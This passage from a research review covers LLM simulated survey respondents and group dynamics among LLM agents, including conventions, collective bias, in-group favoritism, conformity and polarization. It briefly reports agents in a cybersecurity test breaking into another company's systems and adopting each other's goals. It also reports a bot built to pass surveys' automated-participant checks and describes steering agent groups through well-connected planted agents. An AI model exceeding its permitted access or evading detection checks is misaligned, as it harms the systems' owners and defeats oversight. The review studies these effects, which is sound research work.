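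A more expensive option is to train a model on people's known opinions. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) did this for Swiss candidates, German parties and US voters, using step-by-step reasoning. The approach generally did better than the methods it was compared with, but neutral positions remained hard to predict and accuracy varied across the political spectrum.

### Simulated experiments

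Some researchers use simulated participants in experiments to measure the difference between two conditions. This might be easier than predicting opinions, because an error that affects both conditions equally would cancel out. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HumanStudy-Bench* by rerunning 12 well-known experiments with ten models and four ways of setting up the simulated participants. They checked whether the models showed the same effects as people, and whether the effects were the same size.

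Agreement with the human results was limited and inconsistent. It depended heavily on the setup, and neither larger models nor a mixture of models reliably improved it. Because the researchers deliberately chose classic experiments, the models' training data probably included descriptions of many of them, which could make agreement higher than it would be on new experiments. Suchecki and Florès cite a more favorable study, in which digital twins reproduced the average effects seen in people but revealed little about which individuals would differ from the average.

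### The case for using them

The best argument for simulated respondents is that they make it cheap to prepare a study of real people. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list words that describe Democrats and Republicans, for $29 in total. Human judges thought a person had written 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists and 61.7 percent of the lists that people had actually written. A researcher could use simulated answers to find confusing questions or choose which ideas to test. Wang and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that simulation may be reasonable for pilot studies or when the material would distress real participants.

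Simulation can also work when a company needs only a ranking. Suchecki and Florès describe a project with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive covering 57 surveys about personal-care products. The model wrote free-text reactions, and a program converted them into ratings. These ratings were used to rank products by how much people wanted to buy them, and the ranking was about 90 percent as reliable as repeating the survey with people. Suchecki and Florès support using simulated respondents to test questionnaires and compare broad segments of a population, but not to study differences within a segment.

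In each of these uses, either a mistake does little harm or someone will check the result against real people. The case for simulating respondents is much weaker when the simulation is the only evidence.

### Who gets misdescribed

Companies often want to know which group to target. Chen and colleagues found that using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to simulate respondents would have identified the wrong group in 50 percent of cases on the US survey and 72 percent on the World Values Survey. The simulation also exaggerated divisions between groups. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated ones differed by 74. A government that relied on this simulation would wrongly conclude that its citizens were sharply divided by education on this question.

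The errors affect some groups more than others. Lutz and colleagues found the most stereotyped and least varied self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other racial and ethnic groups. Penn State reports similar results from a comparison of more than 1,500 AI personas with real people. The models used more of the stereotyped language often applied to minority groups.

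Simulated samples also tend to leave out unusual members of any group and people with weak opinions, such as independents and those who don't care about politics. A simulated public is therefore likely to look more engaged and more divided along group lines than the real one.

Wang and colleagues object to some simulations even if they become more accurate. They point out that researchers have a history of studying disability by blindfolding sighted people instead of asking blind people, and that others have often spoken for disabled people while ignoring what they wanted. Groups that are hard to recruit also have the fewest real answers to check the model against, which weakens the possible argument that a simulated answer is better than none for them.

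### Models that answer real surveys

Simulated respondents can also end up in surveys meant for people. Many online surveys pay their participants, so having a model fill them in can be profitable. For a 2025 paper in PNAS, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that answered surveys while keeping to an assigned demographic profile. It cost about five cents per completed survey and passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated participants.

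Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The numbers are small because the race was close. If a candidate leads by one point in a poll of 1,500 people, 16 extra responses for the opponent reverse the result. The study shows that such manipulation is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

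Fake responses could distort a survey even if nobody wanted to influence the result. If the models writing them behaved like those in the European study, the public would look more interested in politics, and people's opinions would look more predictable from their backgrounds. Researchers also use surveys to check how accurate simulated respondents are. If models had written some of the "human" answers, the simulations would seem more accurate than they are.

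## How groups of models settle on shared conventions and biases

Simulated respondents answer separately, but when agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. A slight preference in one answer can then influence the next. This can produce a collective bias, a preference that appears in a population of agents even though no single agent shows it when tested alone.

The clearest evidence comes from conventions, which are shared choices among equally good options, such as which side of the road to drive on. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of models play the naming game, a standard experiment on how people come to agree on a word when nobody is in charge.

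### The naming game

In the main version, 24 agents all run on the same model and choose from ten letters, which serve as the names. The game repeats these steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the ten names in a fresh random order, along with a record of its last five plays. The record shows what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it got. It then picks a name.
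3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the play to each agent's record and drops the oldest one if there are more than five.

The prompt describes a two-player game in which the agent should maximize its own points. It doesn't mention a group, so no agent has a reason to aim for agreement among all 24. The model's weights stay fixed during the game, and only the records change.

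Ashery and colleagues ran the game with the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of every model settled on a single name, and all but Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by round 15. (In the team's later papers, a round has as many pairings as there are agents.) Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also converged.

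Much simpler programs that follow fixed rules also converge, so the groups' choice of name is more surprising than their agreement. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on "A", but single agents already picked "A" overwhelmingly on their first play. On the ten-letter list, which left out "A", single agents running on Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant preference, yet their groups settled on some letters more often than others.

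### How a fair first choice leads to a skewed outcome

To find out where the skew came from, the researchers cut the list to two names, Q and M. In 10,000 first plays, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 percent of the time, not significantly different from an even split. But all 40 of its groups settled on M.

Suppose agent 1 picks Q and agent 2 picks M, so both lose 50 points. After a failure, Llama 3.1 nearly always switches to the name its partner used. Agent 1 now has a 95 percent chance of picking M, and agent 2 has a more than 99 percent chance of picking Q. If the program pairs them again, they will most likely swap names and fail again.

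Each agent has now failed with both names. A model that treated the names alike would return to its first name equally often whether it was M or Q, but Llama 3.1 returns to M more often. Agent 2, which started with M, returns to M 85 percent of the time, while agent 1, which started with Q, returns to Q only 45 percent of the time. Both agents are therefore more likely to pick M. The chance that they match on M is 0.55 × 0.85, or about 47 percent, compared with 0.45 × 0.15, or about 7 percent, for Q.

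In a group of 24, an agent's next partner is usually a different agent, but the same percentages apply because the agent's choice depends only on its own record. After a success, agents repeat the name more than 99 percent of the time, so matches on M lead to more choices of M, which other agents then see. Averaged over the most likely records, M's share of choices was 50.8 percent on the first play, 48.7 percent on the second and 56.3 percent on the third, so a test of the first or second play would have missed the bias.

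So the behavior of single agents is enough to produce a collective bias. The bias comes from how the model responds to a history of plays, which a test without a history can't detect. Ashery and colleagues do not explain why Llama 3.1 treats the two letters differently.

The other models also chose almost evenly on their first play. Llama 3 groups settled on M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 groups in 36 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups in 26. The result for Claude is weak evidence of a bias, since 40 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. The outcome also depends on the pair of names. Llama 3 groups settled on "Alice" over "Bob" in every run, but on "F" over "J" in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

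Models can develop this kind of bias without post-training. Ashery and colleagues also tested the base model of Llama 3.1 with two random strings that it initially chose about equally often. By the second play, it chose one of them 63 percent of the time. However, they tested only the base model's early choices, not whole groups.

### Committed minorities

To test how well a convention withstands dissent, the researchers started with groups in which every agent's record showed only matches on one name. They then made some of the agents use the other name on every play. The group stayed mixed if there were too few of these committed agents, but everyone else switched once there were enough. The table shows how many it took.

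| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In three of the four models, M was harder to overturn than Q, as we would expect if the model is biased toward M. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any dissenters. In Llama 2 groups, dissenters had to make up two thirds of the group to overturn M. The differences between models are only approximate, because the Llama 3 groups were larger, had a memory of three plays instead of five, and were run only three times per condition.

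A similar experiment on people, published in 2018, found a threshold of about 25 percent. Claude's threshold is close to this, but the human figure is a poor guide to models in general. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on twelve small open models as part of a wider audit of simulated societies. Ten of them formed conventions. Of the seven with a measurable threshold, two had thresholds of 20 percent, just below the human range, and five had thresholds of 30 percent or more.

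### The effect of group size

All of these groups were small. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied group size from two agents to many thousands. They used eleven word pairs from a stereotype benchmark, such as "her" and "his", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

Running a model for every choice in such large groups would take too much computation. Instead, the researchers calculated in advance how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible record of up to five plays. With two words, there are 1,365 such records. Simulated agents then chose words at random using these probabilities. To check this shortcut, the researchers compared the stored probabilities with answers that Phi-4 wrote for 64 records. Four differed significantly, about as many as chance alone would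 produce.

In groups of 24, interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both provided an example of each:

- It amplified a preference. Single agents leaned toward "Mexican" over "American", and groups leaned further.
- It created a preference. Single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favored "African".
- It reversed a preference. Single agents leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups more often settled on "gay".

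The direction also depended on the model. Groups of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences between the two words. These results show that a first choice can be a bad guide to what a group will do, even with words that matter socially. They do not reveal attitudes toward women or gay people, because the words were only labels in a matching game.

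Llama 3.1's preference for "straight" reversed only in groups of six or more. Larger groups were also more predictable. For nearly every model and pair of words, all groups above a certain size settled on the same word. This size ranged from two agents (Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White").

Group size matters because luck has more influence in a small group. If ten agents choose at random between two words, one word gets at least seven of the ten choices about a third of the time, and that early lead can decide the outcome. If 10,000 agents choose at random, a 70 percent share for either word practically never happens. Without a large early lead, a slight but consistent bias in how the agents respond to their records has time to take effect.

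Flint and colleagues explained the predictable outcomes with a mean-field method, which calculates what would happen in an infinitely large group. Chance has no effect in such a group, so the method can track the fraction of agents with each possible record instead of following individual agents. It uses these fractions and the stored probabilities to calculate how often agents with any two records will meet, what they will choose, and how the fractions will change. Repeating this calculation shows where the group is heading.

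The fractions usually stop changing only when every record contains a single word. The researchers then checked whether that state was stable, meaning that the group would return to it if a few agents strayed. For some pairs, only one of the two words was stable, so the group had to settle on that word. For others, both words were stable, and the starting point determined which one the group adopted. But every group starts with empty records, so large groups all follow nearly the same path to the same word. In Llama 3.1, neither word was clearly stable for "old" and "young" or for "less" and "more", and large groups never agreed on either.

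### Who meets whom

The method assumes that any agent can meet any other, which is rarely true of agents doing real work. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents in networks where most could meet only a few others. The word that groups usually settled on stayed the same in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, and the other two involved GPT-4o. Groups of 10,000 always settled on "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but 95 percent settled on "he" when each agent had only four fixed neighbors.

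The network also affected how easily committed agents could overturn a convention. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had far more connections than the rest, committed agents in random positions typically had to make up 16 percent of the group. The threshold rose to 35 percent when they had the fewest connections and fell to 3 percent when they had the most. Someone could therefore change what such a group does by placing a few committed agents in well-connected positions, without hacking any of the others.

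Most of these experiments used copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families and found that the stronger model's convention took over. The study attributes this to a tendency, more pronounced in larger models, to repeat the most common name in the record.

### Recall of published experiments

The naming game is decades old, and descriptions of it are probably in the models' training text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may therefore be reproducing published results. They showed 14 models the game's instructions and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a name that had worked. Many, though fewer, also predicted that everyone would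 converge on one choice. Replacing the letters used as names with random strings, as Ashery and colleagues did in one check, would not hide the structure of the game.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the matching name after a success, which would make convergence trivial. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues defend such a rule as a standard part of the naming game. The group-size study provides better evidence because its simulated agents converged without a rule that removed options, using only a record and the model's own probabilities.

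On the question of recall, the reply points out that the models misunderstood the situation. When asked whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, every model tested answered one opponent. Recalled advice for two players would not produce agreement in a group, because different pairs would settle on different names.

This is a good argument against the simplest version of the objection. If all agents did was repeat a name after a success and take their partner's name after a failure, two agents who chose Q and M would swap names, leaving one of each, and the group would never converge. Agreement has to come from how agents respond to longer records. But a habit of choosing the most common name in the record could be enough, and a model could have learned that habit from text about coordination games or from almost any other text. So the argument doesn't rule out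 that convergence depends on what the models had read. Ashery and colleagues concede that whether a prompt overrides a model's prior knowledge is difficult to test conclusively.

Bin Tareaf's audit gives another reason for caution about convergence. In five of the small models, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first twenty interactions, because every agent saw the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, the groups still agreed but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. (Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start.) Groups formed conventions even when agents earned points for mismatches instead of matches, which suggests that some agents were following a shared favorite or a familiar pattern more than the rewards.

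The reply is much stronger on collective bias. The models couldn't have learned from published experiments that Llama 3.1 groups should choose M over Q, or that GPT-4o groups should settle on "his" and Phi-4 groups on "her". Recalling the standard advice also can't explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned a working convention without any dissenters. The thresholds for committed minorities ranged from 0 to 67 percent, while the best-known human result is 25 percent, which is further evidence against recall. However, that range undermines the reply's claim that the tipping points match those in human experiments.

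For anyone who uses groups of agents, whether a bias will appear matters more than where it comes from. A bias from the model's training data still affects which option the group favors.

### Testing for collective bias

Many bias tests give a model a question with no history, as in the first play of the naming game. Llama 3.1 would have passed such a test on Q and M, but its groups would then have chosen M every time. A developer who plans to run many copies of a model together should also test how it responds after seeing other agents' choices, using the planned number of agents and the planned connections between them.

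It is less clear how well findings from the naming game apply to work without explicit scores. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that rewards for matching largely determine that a convention will form. They contrast this with an agent told to "get a good deal" on supplies for a company, which also tends to be helpful to the seller's agent. No payoff table predicts which conventions would develop among many such agents. Explicit rewards are not always necessary for a convention to form, though. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), 24 GPT-4o agents came to favor one of three names without any stated reward.

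Calculating in advance what a group will settle on is practical only for very simple choices. An agent that chooses between two names and remembers up to five plays can have 1,365 possible records in memory, but with ten names it can have about 10 billion. Agents that exchange ordinary messages have far more possible histories, so the only way to find out the result may be to run the group several times at full size.

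## How groups of models take sides, conform and polarize

In the naming game, all the agents belonged to one population and usually ended up agreeing. When a population contains groups, agents may instead favor their own group, repeat its mistakes or split into opposing camps.

Several earlier studies reported that agents favor their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the group label causes this favoritism or whether agents copy favoritism they have seen. The experiments covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

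### Separating the label from the history

Each of Chen's societies has eight agents in two groups with names such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between two others, one from each group. The program adds each allocation to the logs of the agents involved, along with their groups. By the end, an agent's log has about thirty entries showing what it gave, what it received and from whom.

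Each agent then makes a series of single decisions about how to divide points between one candidate from each group. It has no memory of its other test decisions. From one decision to the next, Chen changes only whether the prompt shows the group labels or whether it includes the log. Favoritism is the number of points for the in-group candidate minus the number for the out-group candidate. Two differences then separate the causes:

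label effect = favoritism with labels but no history − favoritism with neither

history effect = favoritism with labels and history − favoritism with labels but no history

Chen ran the experiment in two versions. In the free version, the agent gives away all ten points. In the costly version, it can keep some or all of them.

When giving was free, the label effect in GPT-4.1-mini was 6.23 points. If the agent would otherwise have split the points evenly, the label would shift the split to about 8.1 to 1.9. History added only 0.42, which could easily be chance. When the agent could keep points, the label added 1.84 and history added 3.77. The table shows the same comparison for some other models.

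| Model | Free: label effect | Free: history effect | Costly: label effect | Costly: history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
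| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

In most of the OpenAI models, the history effect grew with the number of rounds. It also extended to strangers. When the log included two newcomers, one from each group, who had not yet dealt with anyone, history still added 3.49 points of favoritism in GPT-4.1-mini.

The size of the history effect depends on the prompt's wording, especially in weaker models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose changed the effect in GPT-4.1-mini from 3.77 points to −0.10. In the nine stronger OpenAI models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried, so the general claim is reliable only for those models.

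### Why free allocations overstate the label

Giving cost the boys nothing in Tajfel's experiment. Researchers kept this feature when they adapted the experiment for language models, including in the boarding-school experiment by Wang and colleagues and a minimal-group study that Messi Lee published in September 2026. Chen could not find any published minimal-group study of language models in which giving had a cost.

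In a free allocation with no history, the label is the only relevant difference between the recipients. The prompt also tells the agent that its choice won't affect its own points, which may suggest that the task is about group membership. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of ten-to-zero splits fell from more than half to 25 percent. Adding the option to keep points eliminated these splits. The agent kept about four points, and the label effect fell to about 2.6.

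Letting agents divide points freely also hides the effect of history. If the label alone already leads an agent to give nearly all its points to its own group, seeing the group favor itself can't raise that share much.

However, the label effect drops partly because agents that keep points have fewer to give away. An agent that keeps four points has only six left to give, so a gap of 2.6 is 43 percent of what it gives away. GPT-4.1-mini's gap of 6.23 points was 62 percent when agents gave away all ten. The label therefore matters less when agents can keep points, but it still matters. Agents with a history had more points to divide unequally, which inflates the history effect. Nearly all the models kept less than 3 points with a history, compared with between 3.4 and 8.7 without one.

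Refusals can also distort these comparisons. In a minimal-group task reported in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 23.8 percent of cases with no persona, 2.5 percent with an agreeable persona and 1.9 percent with a disagreeable one. A difference in favoritism between these conditions could simply reflect which requests the model answered.

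*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) describes an earlier, much longer simulation, in which groups of 20 agents interacted for 500 turns. The study used six small open models. On each turn, an agent chose how to treat another agent picked at random, for example by complimenting, criticizing or cooperating with it. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, which appeared in later prompts.

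The agents trusted both groups about equally when the labels were hidden, but came to trust their own group more when the labels were visible, by 0.014 in the OLMo model and 0.100 in Qwen3. They did not become more hostile overall but directed more of their friendly actions at their own group, so counting the types of action would not have revealed this bias.

This design can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of past interactions, because a visible label also lets agents remember their experiences by group. The simulation's rules also caused some of the growth, since a friendly action raised trust on both sides. When Lee limited how often agents could cooperate or offer an alliance, the bias shrank in all six models, whereas some theories of human conflict predict that scarcity makes groups more hostile to each other. The result fits Chen's finding that costs weaken the effect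 of a label, but the limit also gave agents fewer opportunities to show favoritism.

### Copying what the group does

Chen replaced the ten live rounds with invented logs to find out what agents learn from a history. The logs followed one of four scripts. In the partisan script, each group favors its own members. In the even-handed script, everyone splits the points equally. In the reversed script, the agent's own group favors the other group. The fourth script shows the usual partisan behavior, except that the in-group candidate has been stingy to the agent and the out-group candidate has been generous. The table shows the favoritism in the decisions that followed, when labels were hidden and agents could keep points.

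| Model | Partisan | Even-handed | Reversed | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

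Favoritism nearly vanished after the even-handed script, and every model favored the other group after the reversed one. This is the best evidence against a fixed loyalty to the in-group. It avoids the arithmetic problem, since greater generosity can't change which group gets more. Recall of Tajfel's results is also an unlikely explanation, because a model repeating them would favor its own group whatever was in the log.

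The last column shows what happened when a candidate's behavior conflicted with the group's. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favored the stingy member of their own group.

Agents can still show favoritism after group labels are removed, because their logs show which group each named individual belongs to. Earlier work treated this favoritism as a lasting group bias, but Chen's results show that the agents were recognizing individuals. When the same candidates received new random names, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

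GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in the live games, partly because all eight agents opened with even splits and so never saw favoritism. After the partisan script, Astra favored its own group by 5.61 points. This favoritism was 4.96 points when the script showed only other agents' allocations, and 0.23 when it showed only Astra's own past allocations. Astra might therefore not stay fair in a population that included partisan agents.

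Like Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly in live games, so a test of live play alone would not have distinguished the two models. But Claude barely copied the partisan script, while it did copy favoritism toward the other group and rewarded a generous outsider. Chen interprets this as a built-in reluctance to favor one's own side.

Chen describes the agents' behavior in general as conformity to the group, which fits Astra well but is less certain for most of the other models. GPT-4.1 showed 5.84 points of favoritism after seeing only the other agents' partisan allocations, and 5.36 after seeing only its own. A model that continues any pattern in its log, including its own past choices, could produce similar results without following a group.

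### Betrayal, disgrace and wealth

Chen also tested whether conformity could predict reactions to new events. In one scenario, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Afterward, the targeted agents rated themselves as belonging more to the other group than to their own. In 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, they also gave much less to members of their own group who had taken no part.

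The most effective repair was a public reprimand of the two offenders by the rest of the group. In GPT-5.6 Terra, favoritism toward the in-group was 2.3 points when nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. We would expect this order if agents look to the group's behavior, since a reprimand reveals more about the group's standards than an apology from two members.

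Agents sometimes acted differently from how they answered questionnaires. When the other group persecuted them and a neutral third group was available, no GPT-4.1 or Astra agents said they would leave their own group, but all of them gave up three points to leave when Chen offered them the chance.

Some familiar human patterns did not appear:

- People often judge a dishonest member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Agents on several models, including o3, were more lenient toward the insider, by 1 to 4.3 points.
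- Social identity theory predicts that people will try to join a higher-status group if they can. When Chen gave groups unequal wealth and offered agents a free move, none accepted in eight of the models, and at most 10 percent accepted in six others.
- One member's generosity did not improve the group's standing. When a member won a prize and shared it, agents in all but the two smallest models treated the rest of that member's group about the same as before.

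An explicit invitation from the richest group attracted 93 percent of GPT-4o agents but at most 3 percent of agents on several stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and o3.

### Following a wrong majority

Agents may also follow their group on questions of fact. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted Asch's experiment for twelve open models and nine kinds of task, including science questions and logic puzzles. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked it again, this time including answers from seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the majority's answer.

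When the prompt did not mention groups, the models conformed 13.3 percent of the time. The rate rose to 16.7 percent when the majority belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when it belonged to a different group. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, people's conformity shifted in the same directions, but much more strongly. They conformed 32 percent of the time without groups, 58 percent with an in-group majority and 8 percent with an out-group majority.

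These averages combine three ways of defining a group. Even when the division into Blue and Green was arbitrary, the models conformed to their own color 16.4 percent of the time and to the other color 4.2 percent. When the groups were AI assistants and humans, the models followed a wrong AI majority 17.4 percent of the time and a wrong human majority 11.8 percent. Conformity to the AI majority was only one point higher than conformity to an arbitrary color, so it may not reflect loyalty to other AIs.

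The researchers then had one of the seven participants give the correct answer. In Asch's research, a single ally reduced conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent, but the models responded differently.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

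The models were more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer when an outsider gave the right one, possibly because the outsider made the group boundary more noticeable. For example, if six AI assistants and one human answer a question, the labels separate the majority from the dissenter. The effect could cause problems when a human reviewer objects to something that several AI reviewers have approved, although it was weakest when the groups were AIs and humans.

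Asking the models to explain their reasoning reduced conformity to 6.7 percent when there were no group labels. The rates for in-group and out-group majorities, 8.1 and 5.6 percent, no longer differed significantly from this. But reasoning costs money, so developers may limit it. Soffer and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jiaming Qu and colleagues in which reasoning made models less likely to accept the majority's answer even when the majority was correct.

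The participants in this experiment were only lines in a prompt, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. Real incidents are more complicated. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had separate tasks but shared discoveries, divided the work and adopted one another's goals. Some called themselves a collective. This is weak evidence of group loyalty, because cooperating may also have helped each agent with its own task.

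Soffer and colleagues recommend that agents commit to an answer before seeing the other agents' answers. Combining many answers improves accuracy only if the agents don't all make the same mistakes, and an agent that copies the majority adds no new evidence.

### Group loyalty against facts

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, defined groups by how similar the agents' personas were. In one example, the main agent is a software engineer who receives one answer from a data scientist (in-group) and another from an artist (out-group). The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

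When both peers gave wrong answers, the agents adopted the more similar peer's answer more often. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the gap for GPT-4o was 4.3 percentage points when the two peers were almost equally similar to it and 20.8 points when their similarity to it differed most. The next table shows the agents' accuracy on the same test when that difference was greatest.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the out-group peer right | Only the in-group peer right |
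|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from the dissimilar peer hardly helped GPT-4o and did not help DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-8B benefited, but much less than it did from a correct answer by the similar peer.

These large differences depend on a direct conflict between two peers. When GPT-4o saw only one peer, it adopted 38.3 percent of the wrong answers from similar peers and 30.8 percent of those from dissimilar ones. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.5 and 72.6 percent, so its main weakness was adopting wrong answers from either kind of peer. The instructions also told agents to answer in character and without reasoning, so a model could have been predicting whom a software engineer would believe rather than showing its own preference.

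Persona similarity mattered more when the questions were harder. Across the 57 subjects of a related test, GPT-4o's favoritism tended to be stronger in subjects where its accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.70). Hiding the peers' personas nearly eliminated the favoritism. Telling the agents to judge each answer by its factual correctness also reduced it substantially, and worked better than two more elaborate methods.

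### Consensus and polarization

On questions of opinion, which have no correct answer to converge on, groups of agents have both settled on a shared view and split into camps. *Agent-based Modeling* (Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues in which networks of agents drifted toward consensus. They stayed divided only when the researchers induced confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports existing beliefs. In a 2025 study by Jinghua Piao and colleagues, thousands of agents formed their own networks and became polarized without such a prompt.

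The difference doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are more partisan, because the agents in the later study also chose their own contacts. Jiang and colleagues examined the effect of choosing contacts, using opinions on gun control and abortion from 5,199 Reddit comments. In each round, every agent connected to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own original one. Some agents ran on a language model and exchanged written arguments. Others followed a formula:

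new opinion = (average opinion of contacts + *ρ* × original opinion) / (1 + *ρ*)

where *ρ* measures stubbornness. Opinions range from −1 to 1. If *ρ* is 1, an agent that started at −0.6 and whose contacts average 0.2 moves to −0.2.

Echo chambers, in which agents mostly hear views like their own, formed in every population because the rule for choosing contacts almost guarantees them. But the populations of language-model agents were less polarized than those that followed the formula. Choosing like-minded contacts is therefore not enough to make these agents' views diverge.

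The language-model agents' opinions converged largely because the agents gave up their own views, so less polarization was not necessarily an improvement. The researchers gave each population a penalty score based on the disagreements between contacts and the distance between agents' current and original opinions, then divided it by the lowest score possible in the same network. This ratio was about five times as high for the language-model agents as for the others, and half of the gap came from agents moving away from their original positions. If such agents represented different users in a discussion, their agreement would be poor evidence that the users had found a compromise.

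Starting opinions also matter. Caticha and colleagues describe an August 2026 study by Batu El and colleagues that used a physics model of magnetism to study communities of agents. The model reproduced consensus, polarization and indifference, and predicted how the agents' opinions would develop from their initial opinions.

### From individual bias to opposing camps

Caticha and colleagues theorize how a slight group bias in individual agents can divide a population. In their simulations, 100 agents discuss a set of yes-or-no questions. Each agent has its own opinions and a level of trust in every other agent. At each step, one agent states an opinion and another updates its views.

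The update depends on how well the message fits what the receiver already believes. Let *a* be how strongly the receiver agrees with the message and *d* how strongly it distrusts the speaker, both between 0 and 1. The fit is

*Z* = *a*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *a*)

The fit is 0.82 when the receiver agrees with a speaker it trusts (*a* = 0.9, *d* = 0.1), but 0.18 when it agrees with one it distrusts (*a* = 0.9, *d* = 0.9). The receiver reduces the conflict by changing its opinion or its trust, mostly whichever it is less sure about. Agreement therefore builds trust, and a message from a distrusted speaker pushes the receiver's opinion the other way.

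To add prejudice, the researchers randomly gave each agent one of two labels and made some of the agents biased. The variable *h* measures agreement on a scale where positive numbers mean agreement and negative numbers mean disagreement. A biased receiver replaces it with

*h* + *b* if the speaker has the same label, or *h* − *b* if the speaker has the other label

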